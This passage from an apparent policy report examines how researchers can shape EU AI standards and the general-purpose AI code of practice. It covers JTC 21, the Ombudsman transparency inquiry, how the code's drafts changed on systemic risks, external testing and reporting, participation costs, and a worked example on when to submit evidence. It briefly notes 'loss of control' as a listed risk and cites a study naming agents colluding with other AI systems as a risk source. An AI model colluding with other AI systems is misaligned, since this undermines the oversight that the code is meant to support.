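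The Commission can also write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, under Article 41 of the Act. Like cited standards, they give companies a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to use guidance, which doesn't carry the presumption, to fill the gaps left by the delays. For now, common specifications are more useful to the Commission, as a way to put pressure on JTC 21, than to a researcher with a proposal.

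A member state or the European Parliament can raise a formal objection to a harmonised standard that does not fully satisfy the law. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A researcher cannot start this procedure alone and would have to convince a government or the Parliament that the fault is serious.

Such an objection succeeded in part against EN 474-1, a safety standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators. Germany objected that the standard did not ensure that drivers could see enough of the area around their machines. The Commission listed the standard with a warning that its visibility provisions gave no presumption of conformity. The objection changed the standard's legal effect but not its wording, so comparing drafts alone would not reveal the change.

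An objection to an AI standard would probably need similarly concrete evidence. For example, a government could point to hiring tools that passed the required test and then rejected qualified applicants because of typing mistakes. Objecting over a risk that researchers expect but have not yet observed would be harder, because the draft risk management standard does not necessarily include experimental research in the state of the art.

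### The dispute over secrecy

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the public to know which companies and organisations JTC 21's experts worked for, and which clients the consultants among them represented. It also asked for the minutes and working documents, and for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

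It mainly argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights, so the public should be able to see who writes them and how. It relied partly on *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, added that JTC 21 has to make discretionary choices about safety and rights as well as technical choices.

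The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, because standards bodies sell their texts. DIN, for example, charged at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard while the German public enquiry was open (DIN, 2026).

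The commercial argument is reasonable for draft text but weak for a list of experts' employers, because nobody sells such a list. The Commission said it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It had earlier told the complainant that protecting personal data was one reason not to share the minutes widely. It also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but JTC 21 could require experts to disclose their interests without excluding anyone.

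The Commission's legal position was also less settled than its reply suggested. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its reviews were meaningful and substantive. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman published a news item with that request as its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency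 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it has ways to act on them. Its standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The Commission also gives them grants for the AI standards. It could ask for more disclosure in a future request or as a condition of a grant.

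### Tracing influence without the minutes

Comparing the enquiry draft with the published standard gives outsiders level 3 evidence at most on the five-level scale. Level 4 requires the committee's written replies to comments, which are working documents closed to outsiders.

Interviews are also harder to use than in the United States. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct bars experts from revealing who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, without consent, unless the official minutes include this. An expert can describe their own proposal but may be unable to say who opposed it or who had already suggested it. This makes it difficult for anyone outside the committee to check ANEC's statement that it contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning".

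The Commission's reviews make it even harder to tell whose comment changed a draft. If a trade union and the Commission's AI Office both ask for a clearer clause and the committee rewrites it, the union may honestly believe that its comment was decisive. The Commission's comments would suggest another explanation, but outsiders can't see those either.

A researcher who publishes a test or data, with a date, before submitting it to the committee can make a later claim that it influenced the standard easier to check. CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy generally lets contributors keep using their own material, as long as this does not harm the use of the joint text. If a distinctive method from that publication later appears in the standard, outsiders can at least see where it was published first.

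## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: experts as authors

Experts in JTC 21 can propose wording, but the committee and the national bodies decide what happens to it. Thirteen outside experts wrote the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI themselves. Some of them had previously given input to consultations. Markus Anderljung had pressed NIST to cover catastrophic risk in its AI framework, and Rishi Bommasani had helped develop the idea of marginal risk that NTIA later used. Marta Ziosi is a co-author of the interview study on ISO and IEC's AI standards.

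### Why general-purpose models have a code

The AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, but none exists for general-purpose models. The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. CEN and CENELEC could hardly have finished a standard in that time, so Article 56 provides for a code instead. The drafters called it a possible "bridge" to a later standard.

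The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The experts who wrote it assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. The Act attaches a presumption of conformity to cited standards and common specifications, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the code's benefit when it uses that term for it. According to the preamble to the third draft, following the code was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

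By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and a participant's website, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, reports that it refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act and prove its compliance by other means.

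### How the drafting worked

The European Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographic balance. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, three of which wrote the safety chapter. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

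About 1,000 people and organisations took part. They could speak at working group meetings, answer polls and send written comments. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the minutes were to be shared with all participants, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs also met national governments and members of the European Parliament.

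The code's chairs could adopt any request that persuaded them without the committee agreement that a project editor at ISO needs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to find the code adequate afterwards.

The schedule was tight. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and comments were due two weeks later. The feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed one response per organisation. Answers could run to 2,000 characters on transparency and copyright but only 500 (about 80 words) on systemic risk, though researchers could attach a longer document at the end. The chairs received 354 responses and published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. They received 336 responses to that draft and published the third in March 2025.

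The AI Office kept the responses confidential, so outsiders can read only those that respondents published or that surfaced elsewhere. But the second draft includes boxes, headed "Explanation of changes", describing what kinds of participants had asked for a change and how the chairs had responded. JTC 21 and NIST provided no equivalent. The boxes seldom name an organisation, so they can support level 4 on the five-level scale for a group such as model providers, but much less for any single submission.

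The table shows how the safety chapter changed on the points participants disputed most. The final wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the official text.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Five; automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four; discrimination is no longer among them |
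| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Needed if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Needed unless the model is similar to a safe one or no qualified tester can be found |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Must match what the company used internally | Must give the reasoning behind the release; due at release | Due at release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
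| Publication | Safety reports | Safety reports or similar documents, with commercial secrets removed | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### Which risks count as systemic

The first draft listed six risks, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The final list has four entries:

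- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Civil society groups had wanted more on fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that its recitals mention bias and discrimination. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used its *EU AI Act* comments to repeat an objection to the selected risks that it had first made in 2024. The company wanted model developers to be able to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

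*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise between people focused on extreme risks and people equally concerned about rights. The compromise favours the first group. For the four risks listed in the code, companies have to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they have to draw on include discrimination, privacy and the concentration of power. But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic for its model. If it decides that discrimination is, it may set another test of acceptability where risk tiers are unsuitable.

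The evidence that anyone's comments led to the removal of discrimination from the list of systemic risks is only level 1. A legal argument could also explain the removal, because the final text treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker software can also discriminate.

Most safety researchers got the list they wanted, but comments on the drafts can't explain why, since the first draft already contained all four risks. The 427 submissions to the earlier consultation may have helped, and the choice of authors may have too. But the drafters said they had followed the Act's recitals and international practice, so different authors might have produced a similar list.

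The definitions kept changing. In the second draft, the weapons category covered only attacks. The final version covers "attacks or accidents", so a company also has to consider, for example, a laboratory accident that its model made more likely.

### Who tests a model from outside

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the first draft's broad promise of independent testing before deployment. Model providers objected that there were too few qualified testers, that testing could be needlessly burdensome, and that the rule might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory and stricter than the draft proposed.

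The chairs called their revision "a direct response to feedback received from multiple stakeholder groups". They limited outside testing to cases where a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified tester could rely on its own staff. The chairs also defined who counted as a qualified tester, as all sides had requested.

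This is level 4 evidence that providers as a group got the requirement narrowed. The same explanation is also fairly good evidence that their opponents kept it from being dropped, whereas comparing drafts would have shown only the narrowing. The chairs recorded that some respondents wanted testing to be entirely voluntary, set out the opposing view, and kept a conditional requirement.

Industry bodies still called external assessments "burdensome" after the third draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The final text nevertheless makes outside testing the default, with two exceptions. One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks than the older one, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know in detail how the older model works. A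 company will usually know this about its own models but not about a competitor's closed one.

The second exception applies to a company that can't find a qualified tester despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the second draft, the company only had to explain why it had relied on internal testing.

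Researchers gained more from the rules on testing after release. Unless the model qualifies for the first exception, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested a 60-day notice period. Few respondents had opposed this part of the first draft, which probably made it easier to strengthen. But companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher rejected by every company gets no access.

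### What companies must report

The first draft required a company's safety report to match the documents it had used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that lawyers would then want to approve research on systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning that justified releasing the model. Providers also feared that sending a report before release would imply that they needed permission, so the chairs made clear that the report was due at release.

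Providers argued that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs let them remove sensitive commercial information and publish shorter documents instead. All these changes reach level 4 for the groups concerned, because the chairs described each objection and linked the change to it.

The final text goes further, calling for published summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats the summaries as a firm requirement and a significant improvement, since several companies had published no safety framework. They probably are an improvement, but a company could argue that publication is unnecessary in its case. The condition is consistent with what providers had asked for, and this is level 2 evidence of their influence.

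The rules for confidential reports, which go to the AI Office and not to outside researchers, became more demanding over the same period. The second draft required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the records for 12 months. The final text requires them to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a major cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten, and to keep records for five years. Respondents had asked for clearer rules on reporting incidents, but no published explanation connects these deadlines to anyone's request.

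Changes made in response to feedback could be dropped from later versions. Various participants had asked the chairs to restate the main legal protections for whistleblowers, and the second draft did so in a separate commitment. In the final code, not retaliating against staff and informing them about those protections are only examples of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs had warned that feedback accepted in the second draft might not make it into the final code.

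### The dispute over who shaped the text

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, argued that technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the code. Euronews (2025) reported that their investigation drew on interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes one of these papers, a confidential document in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

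Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that in June 2025 the two groups were complaining to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest involving the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The ban on financial interests that the AI Office described applied to the chairs and vice-chairs.

Companies had the opposite complaint. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, said parts of the draft went beyond the Act and would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that industry groups generally still found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too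 much to companies.

The chairs of the safety chapter defended it as "the best framework of its kind in the world". They said it had required difficult trade-offs within legal constraints. The Commission stressed that independent experts had written the code with input from more than 1,000 participants.

Complaints from both sides don't show that the balance was right. The campaigners are correct that companies had a separate channel, and the chairs' explanations confirm that providers' objections led to narrower rules on testing and publication. But the campaigners' main report appeared in April 2025, before the final text, so it couldn't take into account that text's incident deadlines or stronger rights for outside testers. Meta's paper shows what the company wanted, and Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that it didn't get enough of this.

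Companies also had leverage outside the workshops, because the code is voluntary and the chairs needed a text that most leading developers would sign. A campaign group that disliked the result could only criticise it.

### Research since adoption

New research can change what the code requires without any change to its wording. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of relevant research. The draft European standard on risk management is much more cautious about new research.

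Suppose a company concludes from a standard test that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen. A researcher then shows that the test misses this ability unless the model has access to ordinary laboratory software. If the finding seriously undermines the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the company has to update its safety report. The researcher can prompt this update without a committee seat or a comment period, but the company first judges whether the finding is serious enough.

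Researchers have also begun to explain how to apply the text. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework that follows the code's structure. Companies can adapt it, and METR's choices could spread if several do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines how well the safety chapter works for AI agents. It finds that the code's list of risk sources already includes some that matter for agents, such as learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems.

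The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. That measure divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a company can satisfy it by making its head of research the owner of a risk, provided that another executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how the risk is managed.

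The study interprets the measure from its wording, its legal context and its purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into a checklist. The checklist does not amend the code, but it could affect what companies do, especially if AI Office staff use it when they ask a company to explain its arrangements. Signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so the study would carry more weight if the office adopted it as guidance.

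Companies that have signed the code have a more direct way to influence how it is interpreted. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. An outside researcher with a view on an unclear clause has to persuade the AI Office or one of the companies to raise it there.

As of September 2026, the Commission had announced no revision on its page about the code. The chairs had recommended emergency updates in rare cases and a review about every two years, which would put the first review around July 2027. Hugging Face had welcomed the prospect of regular updates. Until a review begins, researchers have a better chance of changing how companies and the AI Office apply the code than of changing its text.

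### What authorship gained

As authors, a few researchers could decide what the first draft contained, and everyone else had to argue against that draft. They could also accept a good idea without a national vote and explain their reasons in public. Some gains for researchers are specific enough to matter in practice, particularly access to models with few safeguards and the limit on how long a company can delay publication.

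Only 13 people had these advantages. Other researchers had two weeks and a short text box to comment on the first draft, and because the responses are confidential, they can't easily show what their comments achieved. The authors also couldn't set acceptable levels of risk for the whole industry. The second draft asked companies to define their risk tiers on a comparable scale where possible, but in the final text each company sets and justifies its own.

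The authors also had no control over how the Commission would use the finished code, and could only make requests as outsiders. On the day it was published, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission in a statement for regular reviews, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and many more technical staff at the AI Office. They also asked it to reconsider the threshold of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, because hundreds of models might soon exceed it.

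## What participation costs and how small organisations gain weight

Few researchers will be asked to write a code of practice. The rest have to spend staff time, and sometimes money, to be heard. This is hard for an institute with five employees, because the routes that offer the most influence over a text also take the longest.

### The price of each route

Philippe Saint-Aubin represented ETUC, the trade unions' Annex III organisation, in JTC 21. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, he said that each standard took two to ten hours a month. Standards generally take two to five years to develop, and those in new fields such as AI take closer to five.

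| Route | Staff time | Duration | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written comment | 25–50 hours (estimate) | Two weeks to two months | Usually none |
| A comment with redrafted text | 50–100 hours, plus any new research (estimate) | One to six months, with follow-up (estimate) | Sometimes a law firm or a commissioned study |
| A seat on a national committee, following one standard | 48–600 hours (calculated from reported figures) | Two to five years | Membership fee, which varies by country; up to about €4,000 a year in travel (estimate) |
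| Editing a standard | At least 750 hours (estimate) | About three years (estimate) | As for a committee seat |

The estimate for a written comment is based on academics' letters to the SEC, which averaged about 5,000 words. A researcher who produces 100 to 200 finished words an hour, including time to read the proposal, would need 25 to 50 hours to write a letter of that length. A short letter about one faulty definition would take much less. Redrafting text takes longer because the new wording has to fit the rest of the document. In JTC 21, somebody must also check the editor's answer and contest it if necessary.

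The estimated time for a committee seat ranges from two hours a month for two years to ten hours a month for five. The top figure is probably too high for most people, since Saint-Aubin needed ten hours only while the group was resolving comments. Someone who stays on the national committee may hardly travel. A delegate to JTC 21 could attend about three plenaries and perhaps one working group meeting a year, which would cost €4,000 at an assumed €1,000 a trip. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of JTC 21. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents.

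Editing a standard is the most time-consuming way to participate. The quality management standard, EN 18286, drew almost 2,400 comments in its internal ballot and public enquiry. An editor who spent ten minutes on each would need about 400 hours to propose answers. Meetings and reading, at ten hours a month for three years, would add 360 hours. Neither figure includes writing the draft. A less contested document, such as an ISO Technical Specification with a single ballot, should take less time.

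### What the hours have bought

Saint-Aubin found that ETUC's suggestions for one 60-page standard were reflected only in a footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the Annex III organisation that represents consumers, recalled that six years of contributions to another standard changed a single line. If ANEC spent as much time as Saint-Aubin reported, that change took between 144 and 720 hours.

Companies may not do much better than small organisations per contribution. David Filip, who led an ISO working group on trustworthy AI and took part in JTC 21, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even industry experts are "lucky" to see one to three of their lines in a final text. Committees rewrite everyone's wording, but a company with six experts makes more attempts.

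Good evidence can also fail to change a standard. ANEC once collected data from burns specialists showing that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe. Industry representatives still kept those temperatures in an international standard. Giovannini attributed this to the cost of safer materials. In a European standard for lifts, manufacturers chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite that standard, so consumers' objections had some effect even after the committee had finished. Both accounts come from Giovannini, and the manufacturers might describe the disputes differently.

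Small groups seem to have had more effect on what a committee worked on. Filip said that Saint-Aubin had shaped the ISO group's plan for future standards. Ansgar Koene, who chaired a group writing a standard on algorithmic bias at the engineers' association IEEE, said that members without computing backgrounds had prompted annexes on cultural differences and on how different countries' laws treat bias. This is fairly good evidence, because Filip and Koene ran the groups and had no obvious reason to exaggerate others' contributions. But a work plan doesn't require companies to do anything, and an annex may not either.

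Organisations that attend irregularly can waste the hours they have already put in. Civil society representatives told the institute that they had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing under their national bodies' rules after missing meetings, and the bodies then disregarded their contributions. When the institute polled civil society groups outside JTC 21, none was certain it could spare the time. The institute's interviews and polls were small and took place before JTC 21 had drafted most of its standards, so they are better evidence of which barriers exist than of how common each one is.

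### The dispute over who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission have given almost opposite descriptions of JTC 21's membership.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own survey |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described as members | Sent members a questionnaire in March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | Not published |
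| Result | Companies and consultancies made up 55% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half |

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission put the total at more than 200. The online search may have missed more public officials than consultants, because consultants can win clients by advertising their standards work, while civil servants have less to gain. The investigators, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

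The survey is harder to assess because its full results are behind a login. The European Commission cited the results in its reply to the Ombudsman without saying how many experts had responded. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

Different categories could explain much of the disagreement. The survey might count a self-employed consultant as an "independent", but Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies. Its four categories also leave out 29 of the 143 people. If all 29 were public officials or others whom the survey would not count as industry, they would make up 45% of the total together with the academics and civil society representatives. Reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants as independents would then give this non-industry group a majority.

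Neither count measures how much work people did. If 12 academics and campaigners each give a working group three hours a month and eight company employees each give it 30, the company employees make up 40% of the members but contribute 87% of the hours. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Another expert heard people from seven countries express very similar opinions in a meeting, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

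The national committees matter more for votes, and some publish their membership. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee and more than half on the French and British ones. Civil society had two of the 89 British members and 4% of the French. These lists are better evidence of an industry majority than the LinkedIn search, although they also leave out hours worked.

Neither count shows whose text the committee accepted. According to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, as its quality management standard. JTC 21 did not do so, but the dispute delayed the European standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay suited companies that preferred international standards.

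### Allies, former officials and mass campaigns

Political scientists have tested three ways for groups to gain weight in US rulemaking, and the results are most encouraging for coalitions. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments signed jointly by several organisations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Software measured how much wording each comment shared with the final rule. Comments from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, shared more wording than those from coalitions of similar organisations. Bipartisan coalitions did no better than others, and neither did those with more money or business members.

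In *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Dwidar suggested that mixed coalitions pool better information, and that their ability to agree makes them more credible to officials with thousands of comments to read. Dwidar also checked whether the software was only detecting passages commenters had quoted from the proposal. Removing these quotations by hand from about 225 comments made little difference to the measure.

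It is harder to rule out that mixed coalitions succeed partly because their requests are easy to grant. Organisations with different interests will tend to sign the same letter only when the request is uncontroversial, and agencies may grant such requests whoever makes them.

Joining a coalition may not be enough to gain influence. Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* examined rulemaking comments from 2004 to 2014 that advocated for people who face more than one kind of disadvantage. Working in a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but a mix of organisations did, and so did financial capacity. An institute proposing a robustness test would therefore probably gain more from the support of a hospital or software company that had run the test than from that of another research institute.

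Hiring former officials looks less useful, at least for written comments. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas studied 50 interest groups that sent 1,849 comments on 1,674 proposed rules between 2000 and 2016. Of the groups' 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked for the federal government. The researchers again compared the comments with the final rules, using software to find matching phrases of at least six words. They found no statistically significant link between a group's share of former officials and how much of its text appeared in the final rule.

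Former officials may still have an effect. Only 49 of the lobbyists had come from federal agencies, so the estimate for people with direct experience of rulemaking is imprecise. Dwidar and Thomas measured only what happened after agencies published their proposals, and they suggest that former officials may be most valuable earlier, when they know what an agency is planning and whom to call. Libgober's finding that companies gained from meetings before a proposal fits that explanation. Business, trade and professional groups employed about 84% of the former officials in the sample, so any early advantage would go mostly to those groups.

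Public pressure campaigns have a weak record too. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* compares 31 rules that attracted mass comments with 45 that did not. Research assistants scored how far each of 256 "coalitions", 102 of them single organisations, got what it wanted. Scores ranged from −2, when a rule moved the opposite way, to 2, when the agency granted most requests. Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly increased success. For example, 15 environmental groups that generated about 944,000 comments on a rule about protected waters scored 1, the same as three groups that ran no campaign on an air pollution rule.

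Coalitions did better when more members of Congress joined them, but legislators sided disproportionately with business. Legislators may also prefer to join coalitions likely to win. The evidence on campaigns is limited, because only 46 of the coalitions ran one, and groups may save campaigns for fights they expect to be hard. Delaying a rule also added little to a coalition's score, although delay is sometimes the goal of a campaign.

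A five-person institute could hardly run a mass comment campaign. According to Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*, just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the public comments that agencies received between 2005 and 2020. A coalition takes time to negotiate, but its members can share the cost of research and drafting.

### Grants and committee posts in Europe

The European Commission reports how much the EU gives each Annex III organisation in an average year, for all its work on standards and not just AI:

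| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

If one specialist costs €90,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for about four people to cover every standard that affects workers. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. A Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of these organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the long process and a shortage of people with the right skills.

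SBS holds a position that money alone does not buy, the convenorship of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. As convenor, SBS can make sure that a small participant gets a hearing, but it cannot impose its own wording. Small firms may want cheaper requirements than consumer or safety groups do, so giving them more influence does not necessarily improve protection for people affected by AI.

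An AI safety institute can't realistically become an Annex III organisation. The EU funds only one in each category, and that organisation must have mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of member states. Liaison status in CEN-CENELEC requires representatives in at least four member countries. Fewer than a quarter of the groups in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop could meet that condition.

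A small group can work through one of these organisations instead. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, receives documents from ETUC by email and comments on them when she has time. A researcher could offer ANEC test results on a consumer product, and ANEC's experts would do the committee work. This would save the researcher hundreds of hours, but ANEC would choose which points to press.

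Individuals can also apply for fellowships from StandICT.eu, a Commission-funded programme that pays for travel or time spent on standards. In 2023 its website gave the impression that it supported only international work, although it could also fund work in CEN-CENELEC. A fellowship could cover the trips in the cost table for an expert with no employer willing to pay, but somebody would still have to follow the standard after the grant ended.

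### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals since 2023

The institute made five main proposals for correcting the imbalance. The EU has put few of them into practice.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Add categories of Annex III organisation and increase funding | The same four remained in February 2026; their funding grew between 2015 and 2023, mostly before the proposal |
| Open StandICT fellowships to more kinds of rights and policy expertise | Unclear |
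| Create or fund a hub for civil society | Partly in place: the Commission has funded some participation, and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness |
| Use common specifications, with wide consultation, if standards fall short | The AI Act allows this and requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum that includes civil society, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any |
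| Create a benchmarking institute | The 2024 Act did not create one; it tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks |

SBS and ETUC started the task group in January 2023, two months before the paper appeared, so the institute can't claim much credit for it. The group's newsletter has about 500 subscribers and gives outsiders some of the information a hub would provide, but not the training or technical staff the institute wanted.

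Common specifications and a benchmarking institute were meant to solve a problem that adding committee seats could not. JTC 21's experts told the institute that they valued civil society's knowledge but did not think a standards committee had the right to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" or what risk to people's rights is acceptable. They wanted lawmakers to settle these questions, which the draft risk management standard leaves to each provider.

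## Choosing when to submit safety evidence

A small institute with a few hundred hours to spare can seldom follow a standard from proposal to publication, so it has to choose a stage. More of the text is open early on, but later drafters then have more chances to undo a change. The institute can compare the stages by estimating the expected effect of a submission at each one:

*expected effect = chance of changing the text × importance of what is still open × chance that the change survives*

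It should then subtract the value of whatever else its staff could have done with the time.

### A worked example

Suppose the institute with the robustness test wants a new standard to require providers to test their systems on altered inputs. It values the full requirement at 100 points and its staff's other research at one point per 100 hours. It could persuade a national body to include the subject in the project's scope, join the working group and draft the clause, or comment at the public enquiry. All the numbers in this example are invented.

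| Stage | Chance of changing the text | Importance of what is open | Chance the change survives | Expected effect | Hours | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing scope | 10% | 100 | 30% | 3.0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Drafting text | 20% | 60 | 60% | 7.2 | 400 | 3.2 |
| Public enquiry | 5% | 20 | 90% | 0.9 | 40 | 0.5 |

The best time to submit safety evidence is during drafting, even though this takes ten times the resources of a comment. The proposal sets the scope, which matters more in principle, but drafters can still turn a sentence in the proposal into a weak clause. By the enquiry stage, only details such as the types of alteration are still open.

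The chance of success and the importance score must describe the same request. Drafters accept small clarifications more readily than new duties, so an institute will overestimate its effect if it combines the chance of success for a clarification with the importance score for a new duty.

Since the inputs are guesses, the institute should check which of them could change the answer. One such input is the chance that the test is flawed. Suppose that chance is 25%, and that a flawed test in a standard would do as much harm as a sound one would do good, because companies would rely on it and drop better tests. The importance of the drafted clause then falls from 60 points to 30, and the net value of drafting falls from 3.2 to −0.4, which makes drafting the worst option instead of the best.

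The values of the other two options don't change, because a scope proposal doesn't have to name the test and the institute can finish checking the test before the enquiry. With these numbers, proposing scope is better than drafting once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 15%. But if a flawed test would be useless rather than harmful, drafting would still be the best option at a 25% chance of a flaw, with a net value of 1.4. The institute therefore needs to consider both how likely a flaw is and what companies would do with a flawed test.

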